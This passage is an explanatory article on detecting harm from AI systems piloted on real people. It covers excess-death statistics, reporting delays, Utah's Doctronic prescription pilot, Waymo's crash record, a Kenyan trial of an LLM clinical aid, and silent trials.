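# Autonomous systems deployed to large populations: detecting a failing pilot before it harms people

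## What counts as a pilot, a failure and a timely warning

A pilot is a limited, time-bound use of a system on real people, meant to inform a decision on wider use. The riskiest pilots test automated interventions, which are systems whose output changes what happens to people, with or without a human approving each case. Software that picks a drug dose is one, even if a doctor signs every prescription, and so is a driverless taxi. Trying such a system on a few thousand people before giving it to millions should reveal a dangerous fault while few people are at risk. Whether it does depends on what somebody measures and how soon the results reach a person who can stop the system.

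Utah has been running such a pilot since January 2026. Under a 12-month contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the company Doctronic may use its software to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The software may extend a licensed clinician's existing prescription for certain chronic conditions by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

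The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the state's safeguards. In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in phase three, physicians check only a random sample. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reported that by October three more companies had pilots in the state and two health systems had signed on.

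### The vocabulary, in one invented example

Suppose a health service lets software renew blood-pressure tablets for 10,000 people for a year. Without the software, 1% of them, or 100 people, would die in that time. This 1% is their baseline mortality, the death rate expected in the same people without the intervention. (It is close to the real rate in England and Wales. *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (ONS, 2026), from the British statistics office, puts the age-standardised rate for 2025 at 914.6 per 100,000.) Now suppose 120 people die. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus expected deaths, here 20. The relative risk is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it, here 1.2% divided by 1%, or 1.2.

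Nobody can observe the baseline, because the same people cannot live through the same year both with and without the pilot. Statisticians estimate it from earlier years or from similar people, and the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* explains that the agency gave up a baseline built on 2013–2019 because, by 2025, those years were too far in the past for their patterns to be a plausible guide. The choice of baseline matters a good deal in a small pilot. If the true baseline in the example were 1.1%, the number of excess deaths would fall from 20 to 10 and the relative risk would fall to 1.09.

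Chance also affects the count. Suppose the service investigates whenever deaths in a year reach 120. If the software is harmless, chance alone would still push the count that high in about 3% of years. Each of those investigations would be a false alarm, a signal of harm when the intervention has not raised the risk. If the software instead raises the risk by a fifth, causing 20 extra deaths a year, the count would reach 120 only about half the time. That proportion is the test's statistical power, the probability that it signals a harm of a given size when the harm is real.

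Reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data that monitors see, can slow the warning and even make a harmful system look beneficial. In the example, ten people die each month. After six months, 60 have died where the baseline predicts 50, so the software has caused ten extra deaths. But if records arrive two months late, the monitor sees only 40 deaths. Anyone who compares those 40 with the 50 expected will wrongly conclude that the software has prevented ten deaths.

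### Three meanings of "before it harmed anyone"

Catching a failing system in time can mean finding the fault before anyone is exposed to it. It can also mean finding the fault after exposure but before injury, for example when the wrong tablets are in someone's cupboard but have not yet harmed anyone. Or it can mean finding the fault after some people have been hurt but before many have.

A rise in deaths can provide only the last of these, because excess deaths are, by definition, above zero only after people have died. Several people must die before anyone could notice, since 101 deaths look just like 100.

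Catching a fault earlier requires other measurements. Before patients are exposed to the software, developers can test it on old records, invented patients, or live cases with its output hidden. After exposure, a fault can be caught before it injures someone only if there is an early sign and somebody is recording it, such as a pharmacist's query, a doctor's reversal of a decision, or a rising level of potassium in the blood.

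Utah's phases match the three meanings in turn. While a physician approves each renewal, an error that the physician notices never reaches the patient. Once physicians review prescriptions only after they have gone out, they have to catch an error before the patient takes the drug. When they review only a random sample, they never see most of the errors. If the software in the invented example wrongly renewed one prescription in 500, that would affect 20 people, and a 5% sample would catch one of those errors on average. The other 19 people would avoid harm only if a pharmacist or their own doctor caught the error, or if they were lucky.

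### How failures differ

Some failures are obvious, such as when the software crashes, prints ten times the right dose or renews a drug it should never renew. Testers can often provoke such malfunctions. In Utah, an outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, although the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. An accuracy test finds such a malfunction if the test cases include the conditions that trigger it.

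A slow loss of accuracy is harder to notice because each output still looks reasonable. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes by what has changed. The patients may differ from those in the training data (covariate shift). The condition may have become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons (label shift). Or the same signs may have come to mean something else, for instance after a change in clinical practice (concept drift). The paper proposes a formal test that compares performance before and after deployment and signals when performance has dropped by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

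Such a test needs the true outcome for each case, and Dolin and colleagues concede that true outcomes are often late, costly or missing. Averages can also hide a failure that affects only one group. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients, and its accuracy then falls to 80% for a tenth of them. Overall accuracy falls only to 93.5%, which is within a two-point tolerance. Accuracy tests can find this kind of failure if someone repeats them on new cases and breaks the results down by group. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

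Accuracy tests do not detect the remaining kind of failure, in which the system works as designed but people change their behaviour for the worse because of it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare dying patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people who would have benefited and gives it to people who gain little.

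An invented example shows how the model's AUC can rise as more patients die. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups is wider.

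A model can also lose accuracy because it helps patients. If it picks out people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then prevent the attacks, its predictions turn out wrong, and a monitor that tracks accuracy would flag it as failing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Their proof shows that good accuracy after deployment cannot establish that patients are better off, but not how common such cases are in real hospitals.

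The professionals' behaviour can change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy. After doctors had got used to software that points out growths in the bowel, they found adenomas, a precursor of cancer, in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4%. This could happen even if the software remained as accurate as before.

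A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a detection aid. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. This is reasonable evidence against a loss of skill, but it does not rule one out. The trial was planned with 5,000 colonoscopies to give it 87% power to detect a five-point improvement while the aid was on, and the uncertainty around the experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%. Doctors may still lose skill, and only measuring their own performance would reveal it.

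### From a death to a decision

In one of the 20 excess deaths in the invented pilot, the software renews a tablet that raises potassium on 1 February, for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail. Her heart stops on 1 March. A blood test between those dates would have given a warning before she died, which no death register can do.

The death then has to enter a dataset. ONS found that the median time to register a death certified by a doctor in England and Wales was eight days from September 2024 to June 2025. Deaths that go to a coroner take longer, with a median of 26 days in 2022, up from eight in 2012, according to ONS figures. Coroners handle sudden and unexplained deaths, so the deaths most useful to a safety monitor tend to enter the data last. These delays depend partly on the law. Scotland registers 95% of deaths within eight days because legislation requires it, according to *Tracking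 Excess Deaths (TRACKED)*.

A registered death can take months to reach a pilot's monitors. Japan publishes its quickest death statistics about two months after the month in which it collects the forms, according to *Excess All-Cause Deaths during Coronavirus Disease Pandemic, Japan, January–May 2020*. The death record also contains nothing about software, so someone has to match it against the list of people in the pilot. In SPOT, an American trial of suicide prevention by online outreach, state death records arrived up to 16 months late. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues remark in *Data Issues With Monitoring Pragmatic Trials* that halting a trial to investigate a death that old would make no sense. The SPOT investigators had to negotiate a different monitoring plan.

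National surveillance is faster than this matching but cannot replace it. The UK Health Security Agency compares deaths in England with expected numbers every week, but its *Weekly all-cause mortality surveillance* does not link an excess to particular causes. Twenty extra deaths would also be too few to notice among the 570,988 that England and Wales registered in 2025.

The wait for the monitor's review adds a further delay. SPOT's monitoring board, an independent group that reviews a trial's results as they accumulate, met three times a year. For the woman in the example, a coroner's 26 days would delay news of her death until 27 March, and a release like Japan's would delay it until the end of May. The board would next meet in mid-July, four and a half months after she died. At the pilot's rate of harm, seven or eight more excess deaths would have occurred by then.

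The people who raise a concern may also lack the power to stop a pilot. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce noted that the board's role is advisory and that the AI policy office keeps the authority to change or cancel the pilot. It also objected that the board may issue such letters only through public meetings. Legislators will decide whether the waiver becomes permanent law, but they depend on what the AI policy office reports to them.

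### How a pilot differs from a trial

A clinical trial comes with obligations that a pilot may lack. In the United States, these depend on whether the activity counts as research, which federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A hospital that introduces a proven procedure and checks its own error rates is doing quality improvement and, under guidance from HHS, the federal health department, needs neither ethics board review nor patients' consent. Under the same guidance, a project may count as research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention and collects outcomes to establish how well the intervention works. Many pilots of automated interventions fit that description closely, but the rules apply only to projects with federal support or a formal commitment to follow them. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* describes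 a separate exemption for federally supported studies of public benefit programmes. Even in trials, an ethics board may waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

The lack of a control group does more to hide harm. When an adverse event is common in the people under study, nobody can tell from a single case whether the intervention caused it. *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a valid judgement then requires comparison with an untreated group. Utah calls its pilot "a controlled test", but the figures it offered to share with the medical board were how often physicians agree with the software and how often the software passes cases to them, both drawn only from people who used it. TechTarget reported that in early results the software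 recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%, and that the reviewing clinicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. Those results are evidence about accuracy, but they don't show whether patients fare better or worse than they would have with an ordinary renewal.

The duty to report also differs. *Data and Safety Monitoring*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, explains that a trial's investigators must write a safety monitoring plan into the protocol and have an ethics board approve it. In a pilot, the contract sets the duty. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two reports and had heard of no serious safety incident. By then, the office and the company had agreed between themselves to adjust what data the company collects, with core safety measures first and public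 health outcomes later.

A project can be called a trial and still give no early warning of harm. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, many trials of changes to services gather no data until the end because their designers consider the risk low, so nobody formally monitors them for harm. Designers could easily make the same assumption about an automated system introduced in a hospital as a change to its paperwork.

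## How many people are harmed before a rise in deaths can be seen

In the invented blood-pressure pilot, 100 of the 10,000 patients would be expected to die in a year without the software. If the deaths are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the usual size of a chance swing) is the square root of the expected number, here 10. The alarm threshold of 120 deaths is two standard deviations above the expected number, and software that causes 20 extra deaths reaches it only about half the time. Software would have to cause more than 20 extra deaths to be detected more reliably.

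### The cost of a signal

Call the expected number of deaths E, and suppose the software raises deaths by a fraction d, so that d = 0.1 means 10% more. To keep false alarms to 2.5%, the monitor signals only when the count passes E + 1.96√E. With the harmful software the average count is (1 + d)E and its standard deviation is √((1 + d)E). For an 80% chance of a signal, that average has to lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold. So the monitor needs

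dE = 1.96√E + 0.84√((1 + d)E)

The left side is the number of excess deaths. Solving for E and multiplying by d gives

excess deaths before a signal ≈ (1.96 + 0.84√(1 + d))² / d

If the software raises deaths by 10%, about 81 people die because of it before the test becomes reliable, alongside 807 who would have died anyway. If it raises deaths by half, 18 people die because of it, and if it doubles them, 10 do. The formula gives slightly low numbers for such small counts, and an exact calculation for a doubling gives about 11. A mild harm therefore kills more people before it is detected than a severe one does, because it takes longer to distinguish from chance, and even then the test would miss one mild harm in five.

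The formula does not include the number of people exposed, so a pilot with 10,000 people and a rollout to a million both need 81 excess deaths to reveal a 10% rise. The only difference is that the deaths accumulate faster in the rollout. The table assumes a baseline mortality of 1% a year. Its waiting times also assume that this baseline is known, and they leave out reporting delay.

| Rise in deaths | Excess deaths, known baseline | Excess deaths, equal control group | Wait with 10,000 exposed | Wait with 1,000,000 exposed |
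|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 165 | 8 years | 1 month |
| 20% | 41 | 86 | 2 years | 8 days |
| 50% | 18 | 39 | 4 months | 31 hours |
| 100% | 10 | 24 | 5 weeks | 9 hours |

The third column is for a monitor who does not know the baseline and instead compares the exposed people with an equally large control group over the same period. Deaths in the control group also vary by chance, so the variance of the difference between the two counts is (2 + d)E, about twice as large as before. The number of excess deaths before the rise can be detected roughly doubles, to about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 + d)/d.

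A "known" baseline is only an estimate. If the true death rate is 10% higher than the estimate, harmless software will look exactly like software that raises deaths by 10%. Monitoring more people does not correct this error, and in a rollout to a million people it would produce a false alarm within weeks. The known-baseline figures are therefore best read as a minimum.

Another reason they are a minimum is that the formula assumes a single look at the data, taken at the right moment. A monitor who looks every month needs a stricter threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

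Counting only deaths from the relevant cause can greatly reduce the number of people harmed before a rise is seen. Suppose only five of the 100 deaths expected each year come from disturbed heart rhythms, and all ten extra deaths each year are of that kind because the software keeps renewing a tablet that raises potassium. Total deaths rise by 10%, but deaths from disturbed rhythms triple. A monitor who tracked only those deaths would need about seven excess deaths and eight months to detect the rise, compared with 81 and eight years for a count of all deaths. However, somebody has to suspect the mechanism beforehand, and death certificates have to record it accurately.

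### What the reporting delay adds

People remain exposed while the records are on their way. The extra cost is

d × annual death rate × people exposed × delay in years

In a population of one million with a 1% annual death rate, a 10% rise causes about 250 extra deaths during a 90-day delay (0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 90/365). Adding the 81 needed for the signal brings the total to about 330, three quarters of which are due to the delay. In the pilot of 10,000 people, the same delay adds two or three deaths.

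In this example, with about 330,000 people exposed, the 81 deaths needed to detect the rise are matched by about as many during the 90-day wait for records. Above that size, faster records would save more lives than a more sensitive test could. With one million people exposed, cutting the delay from 90 days to ten would reduce the deaths during the wait from 250 to 27. With ten million exposed, the first 81 deaths would occur in about three days, and some 2,500 more would follow before the records of those deaths arrived.

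Small pilots, by contrast, can easily miss a moderate rise in deaths. In one year with 10,000 people, a 10% rise would trigger the alarm less than one time in five. Deaths would have to rise by about 29% for the alarm to have an 80% chance of going off, and in a pilot with 1,000 people they would have to double. A year without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the software causes no moderate harm. If the service takes it as proof of safety and extends the software to a million people, a 10% rise that caused ten unnoticed deaths a year in the pilot would cause 1,000 a year.

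A small pilot does protect people, by keeping most of them away from the software. That protection ends when the pilot does.

### When few people or none have died

Developers often report that a system has caused no deaths. The rule of three estimates how high the risk could still be. If each case carries a risk p of death, the chance of seeing no deaths in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit, the highest risk still reasonably compatible with no deaths. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of a thousand patients die, for example, the upper limit is about three deaths per thousand. A record of no deaths therefore shows that a system is at least as safe as some standard only if we would expect at least three deaths in the same number of cases under that standard.

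*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the exact form of this rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

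That is the easiest case, since it assumes no deaths. A fleet with a fatality rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to show the difference with 80% power, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate.

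Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known exactly, though they acknowledge that it is uncertain. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved, so the standard for comparison changes during the years it takes to test a fleet. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the number of test miles needed.

They asked how to prove a car safe. The excess-death formula can also estimate how soon anyone would notice a dangerous one. At the 2013 death rate, software that raised road deaths by 10% could be detected reliably after about 74 billion miles, and software that doubled them after about one billion. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every car in the country ran the same software, they would cover 74 billion miles in nine days. During a 90-day reporting delay, software that raised deaths by 10% would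 cause about 800 extra deaths.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the Google-owned robotaxi company, has almost reached RAND's first milestone. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. At the 2013 national death rate, that distance would result in about three deaths.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a collision between at least five vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, killed one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo and being flung into the road. In the third crash, a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026, after the 271.3 million miles had been driven.

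Two deaths in that distance is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 1.09. But the 3 in the rule of three rises to 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. To bring the limit down to 1.09, Waymo would need to reach a total of about 580 million miles with no more deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for robotaxis because it covers every kind of road and vehicle.

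*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) offers another way to calculate how many more fatality-free miles a fleet needs after a death. Its Bayesian method starts from engineers' confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets its design goal. This brings other evidence into the calculation, but the answer then depends on whether that confidence was justified.

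Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone, but the same miles give strong evidence of a reduction in deaths and serious injuries combined, which it reports as one category. Its cars were in about three such crashes where human drivers would have been in about 58, a reduction of 95%. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company had no such crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have been expected to have 11. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there is unlikely to be more than about 27% of the human rate.

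*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also favours Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. In Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

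The human death rate includes deaths for which the driver was not to blame, so a fair comparison must either count such deaths for Waymo too or exclude them for both. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is the right method. Fault is still useful for finding out what the software gets wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious or had stopped in the wrong place.

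A robotaxi can contribute to a crash without being touched, as one did near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would miss such a crash because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes no-contact crashes because police data on human drivers do not list vehicles that nothing touched. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also leaves out any deaths that robotaxis cause by making other drivers swerve.

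The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and says that it checks each new version by other methods before release. The pooled miles give a fair account of past performance, but a version released this week has no miles of its own. At the fleet's recent pace, which Understanding AI puts at probably more than 100 million miles in seven months, the new version would need about a year and a half to drive 275 million. For most of that time, a fault that made it somewhat more likely to kill could not be detected from the death count.

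### A randomised trial in Kenya

A randomised trial supplies the missing baseline, but it can still have too few deaths to show a rise. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officers were free to ignore it. Penda had already used a nearly identical tool in live care during the quality study reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025).

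The statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, without knowing whose clinicians had the tool. Six family physicians, also unaware of the assignment, then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

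Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, however, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), which is the trial's main result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm.

The two results probably point in opposite directions because each clinic's patients were unevenly split between the arms. The trial randomised clinicians, and each clinician's patients come mostly from particular clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the arm with the tool and 401 in the arm without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, the difference in raw totals partly reflects differences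 between clinics.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. At clinic A, treatment fails for 5% of patients without the tool and 4% with it. At clinic B, it fails for 1% without the tool and 0.8% with it. The tool therefore cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics. Clinic A treats 1,000 patients with the tool and 500 without it, while clinic B treats 500 with it and 1,000 without it. Across both clinics, treatment fails for 44 of the 1,500 patients with the tool and 35 of the 1,500 without it, so the tool appears harmful.

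Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, which is right for a trial designed this way, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one. They also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial had 80% power only to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

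In 2,000 reviewed visits, clinicians who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Correct antibiotic use and patient satisfaction did not differ detectably.

### Was the tool safe?

Reviewers found that none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and six deaths resulted from the tool. In the analysed groups, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. These results are consistent with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them. At the upper end of the interval, the tool would cause about three more deaths or hospitalisations per 1,000 patients.

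The trial's data monitoring committee, a board like SPOT's with the authority to recommend a halt, reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. At the trial's overall rates, it would have seen three or four serious events and probably at most one death. Even if none of the roughly 500 patients with the tool had died or gone to hospital, the upper limit on their true rate of these events, by the rule of three, would have been six per 1,000, above the control group's eventual rate of 3.7. The committee could have caught a gross malfunction or a case in which bad advice plainly led to an injury, but not a moderate rise in deaths.

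The paper's abstract nonetheless concludes that the assistance "was safe", which claims too much. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre used the same words in its announcement, and co-author Alastair Denniston said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can be integrated "safely" into clinical work. In the paper's discussion, Agweyu and colleagues rightly caution that the trial lacked the power to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. They also had not planned a non-inferiority test, which would have checked whether the tool was worse than ordinary care by more than a margin fixed in advance.

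Even if the reviewers could always recognise a serious event caused by the tool, finding none in 4,693 patients leaves an upper limit of about 640 events per million patients, by the rule of three. That risk may be acceptable for a clinic network, given the possible benefits, but it could mean thousands of serious injuries in a country that plans to use the tool in tens of millions of visits.

Some features of the trial also make harm harder to see. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. The difference of 32 is larger than the total number of deaths and hospitalisations in either group, and patients who have died or are in hospital may be harder to reach by phone. The trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a wrong decision is most likely to be fatal. Clinicians in the two groups worked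 side by side, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues note that such mixing could have hidden part of a benefit, but it could equally have hidden part of a harm.

Evidence on individual decisions gives more reason for caution. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that carried red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), an earlier study led by Agweyu, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8% of those it examined, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. A bad recommendation in the notes need not injure anybody, so these figures do not contradict the trial, but they do show a plausible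 way for harm to reach patients.

The tool's benefits are easier to notice than its harms. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" if the tool had not helped her spot a problem that a specialist later confirmed. If a child were sent home because the tool wrongly showed green, nobody in the room would know that anything had gone wrong.

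Simulations run after the first results suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. According to the control-group formula, a trial with 50,000 patients in each arm would have 80% power to detect a rise of about a third in deaths and hospitalisations, or about 40% after allowing for similarities among each clinician's patients. Detecting a 10% rise in deaths alone, at the trial's rate of six in 9,691, would take more than five million patients. The researchers and their partners considered the cost and decided not to extend the trial.

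## Limiting exposure with silent trials and staged expansion

Developers can't detect a moderate rise in deaths until the system has caused dozens of deaths, so they need other ways to limit the number of people harmed. One is staged expansion, in which they expose more people or give the system more independence in steps that each require evidence. A cautious developer of a medical system would take five steps.

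| Stage | What enters | What developers measure | What they should show before moving on | People at risk | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Stored cases with known outcomes | Accuracy, overall and by group | Accuracy above a level fixed beforehand | None | Faults in live data; people's reactions |
| Silent trial | Live cases, with the output hidden | Accuracy, workload, breakdowns | The same accuracy on live cases | None from the software | People's reactions |
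| Human approves every case | Live cases | Disagreements and overrides | Few serious errors in enough cases | Tens to hundreds, behind a human check | Errors that the human also misses |
| Later review of a sample | Live cases, with the output already in effect | Errors in the sample, complaints | A stable error rate, including for risky cases | Thousands | Most individual errors |
| Independent use | All eligible cases | Complaints and health outcomes | Continued safety | Everyone who uses it | Rare errors and slow harms |

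### Past records

Testing on past records puts no patient at risk, and developers can include as many rare or difficult cases as they can find. But the stored cases may not resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

Doctronic's main evidence before its Utah launch had this weakness. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a study co-written by the company's founders compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. The four mismatches are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 1.8%. More importantly, the study didn't test renewals. Urgent-care visits usually concern new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient.

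### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, but its output is hidden and changes nothing. The trial can reveal that live data arrive late or in the wrong format, or that current patients differ from those in earlier records.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The AI software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue. In June and July 2024 the software analysed 13,802 X-rays ordered by family doctors, without showing staff the results. Few of those patients would have had cancer, so the researchers also ran the software on 1,282 older X-rays from people with confirmed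 lung cancer.

When 18 types of abnormality triggered priority, the software caught 90.8% of the known cancers and moved 10.8% of the live X-rays up the queue. With 41 types, it caught 97.3% of the cancers but gave priority to 37.9% of the X-rays, which would leave urgent cases waiting behind many others. The clinicians chose 32 types, so the software caught 95.9% of the cancers and gave priority to 21.6% of the X-rays. The silent trial supplied the workload figures, which a hospital could not have got from cancer patients alone.

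The accuracy figures are weaker. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and the researchers assumed that 1% had a detectable tumour. On that assumption, 99.95% of the X-rays without priority showed no detectable cancer, but software that gave priority to nobody would score 99%. The 95.9% covers only cancers where the original radiology report had already described an abnormality. The researchers also chose the 32 abnormalities partly using the same patients on whom they then tested the choice, which tends to inflate the result.

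By their estimate, about six of 138 cancers in the live group would not have received priority. Whether those patients would be worse off depends on how much longer they would wait while radiologists read other people's X-rays first. The silent trial could not measure this delay because it did not change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays.

A silent trial cannot show harm that arises from how people react to a system's output. When medical software is tested this way, clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect patients' treatment or how many of them die, whether the software is excellent or dangerous.

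A silent trial can't show how alerts will change doctors' behavior. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors working alone catch 15 of them. In a silent trial, the software flags 16, and the doctors, who cannot see the flags, catch three of the four it misses, so together they seem able to catch 19. Once the alerts go live, the doctors look less closely at patients without an alert and miss all four. They have also seen so many false alerts that they dismiss four of the 16 correct ones. They now catch 12, three fewer than without the software, although it is as accurate as it was in the silent trial. Alerts can do harm in practice too. In an American trial of kidney-injury alerts, deaths were higher with the alert at two of the six hospitals.

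Many silent trials leave even the system's accuracy uncertain. A 2026 scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that published silent trials mostly report AUC and similar scores. Far fewer compare the output with what on-site clinicians found, and few examine how staff would use it. A hospital could study staff use safely by showing clinicians the output on closed or simulated cases, though they may behave differently when treating a current patient.

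### A physician approves every renewal

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the software moves from past records to real patients with no silent trial in between. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

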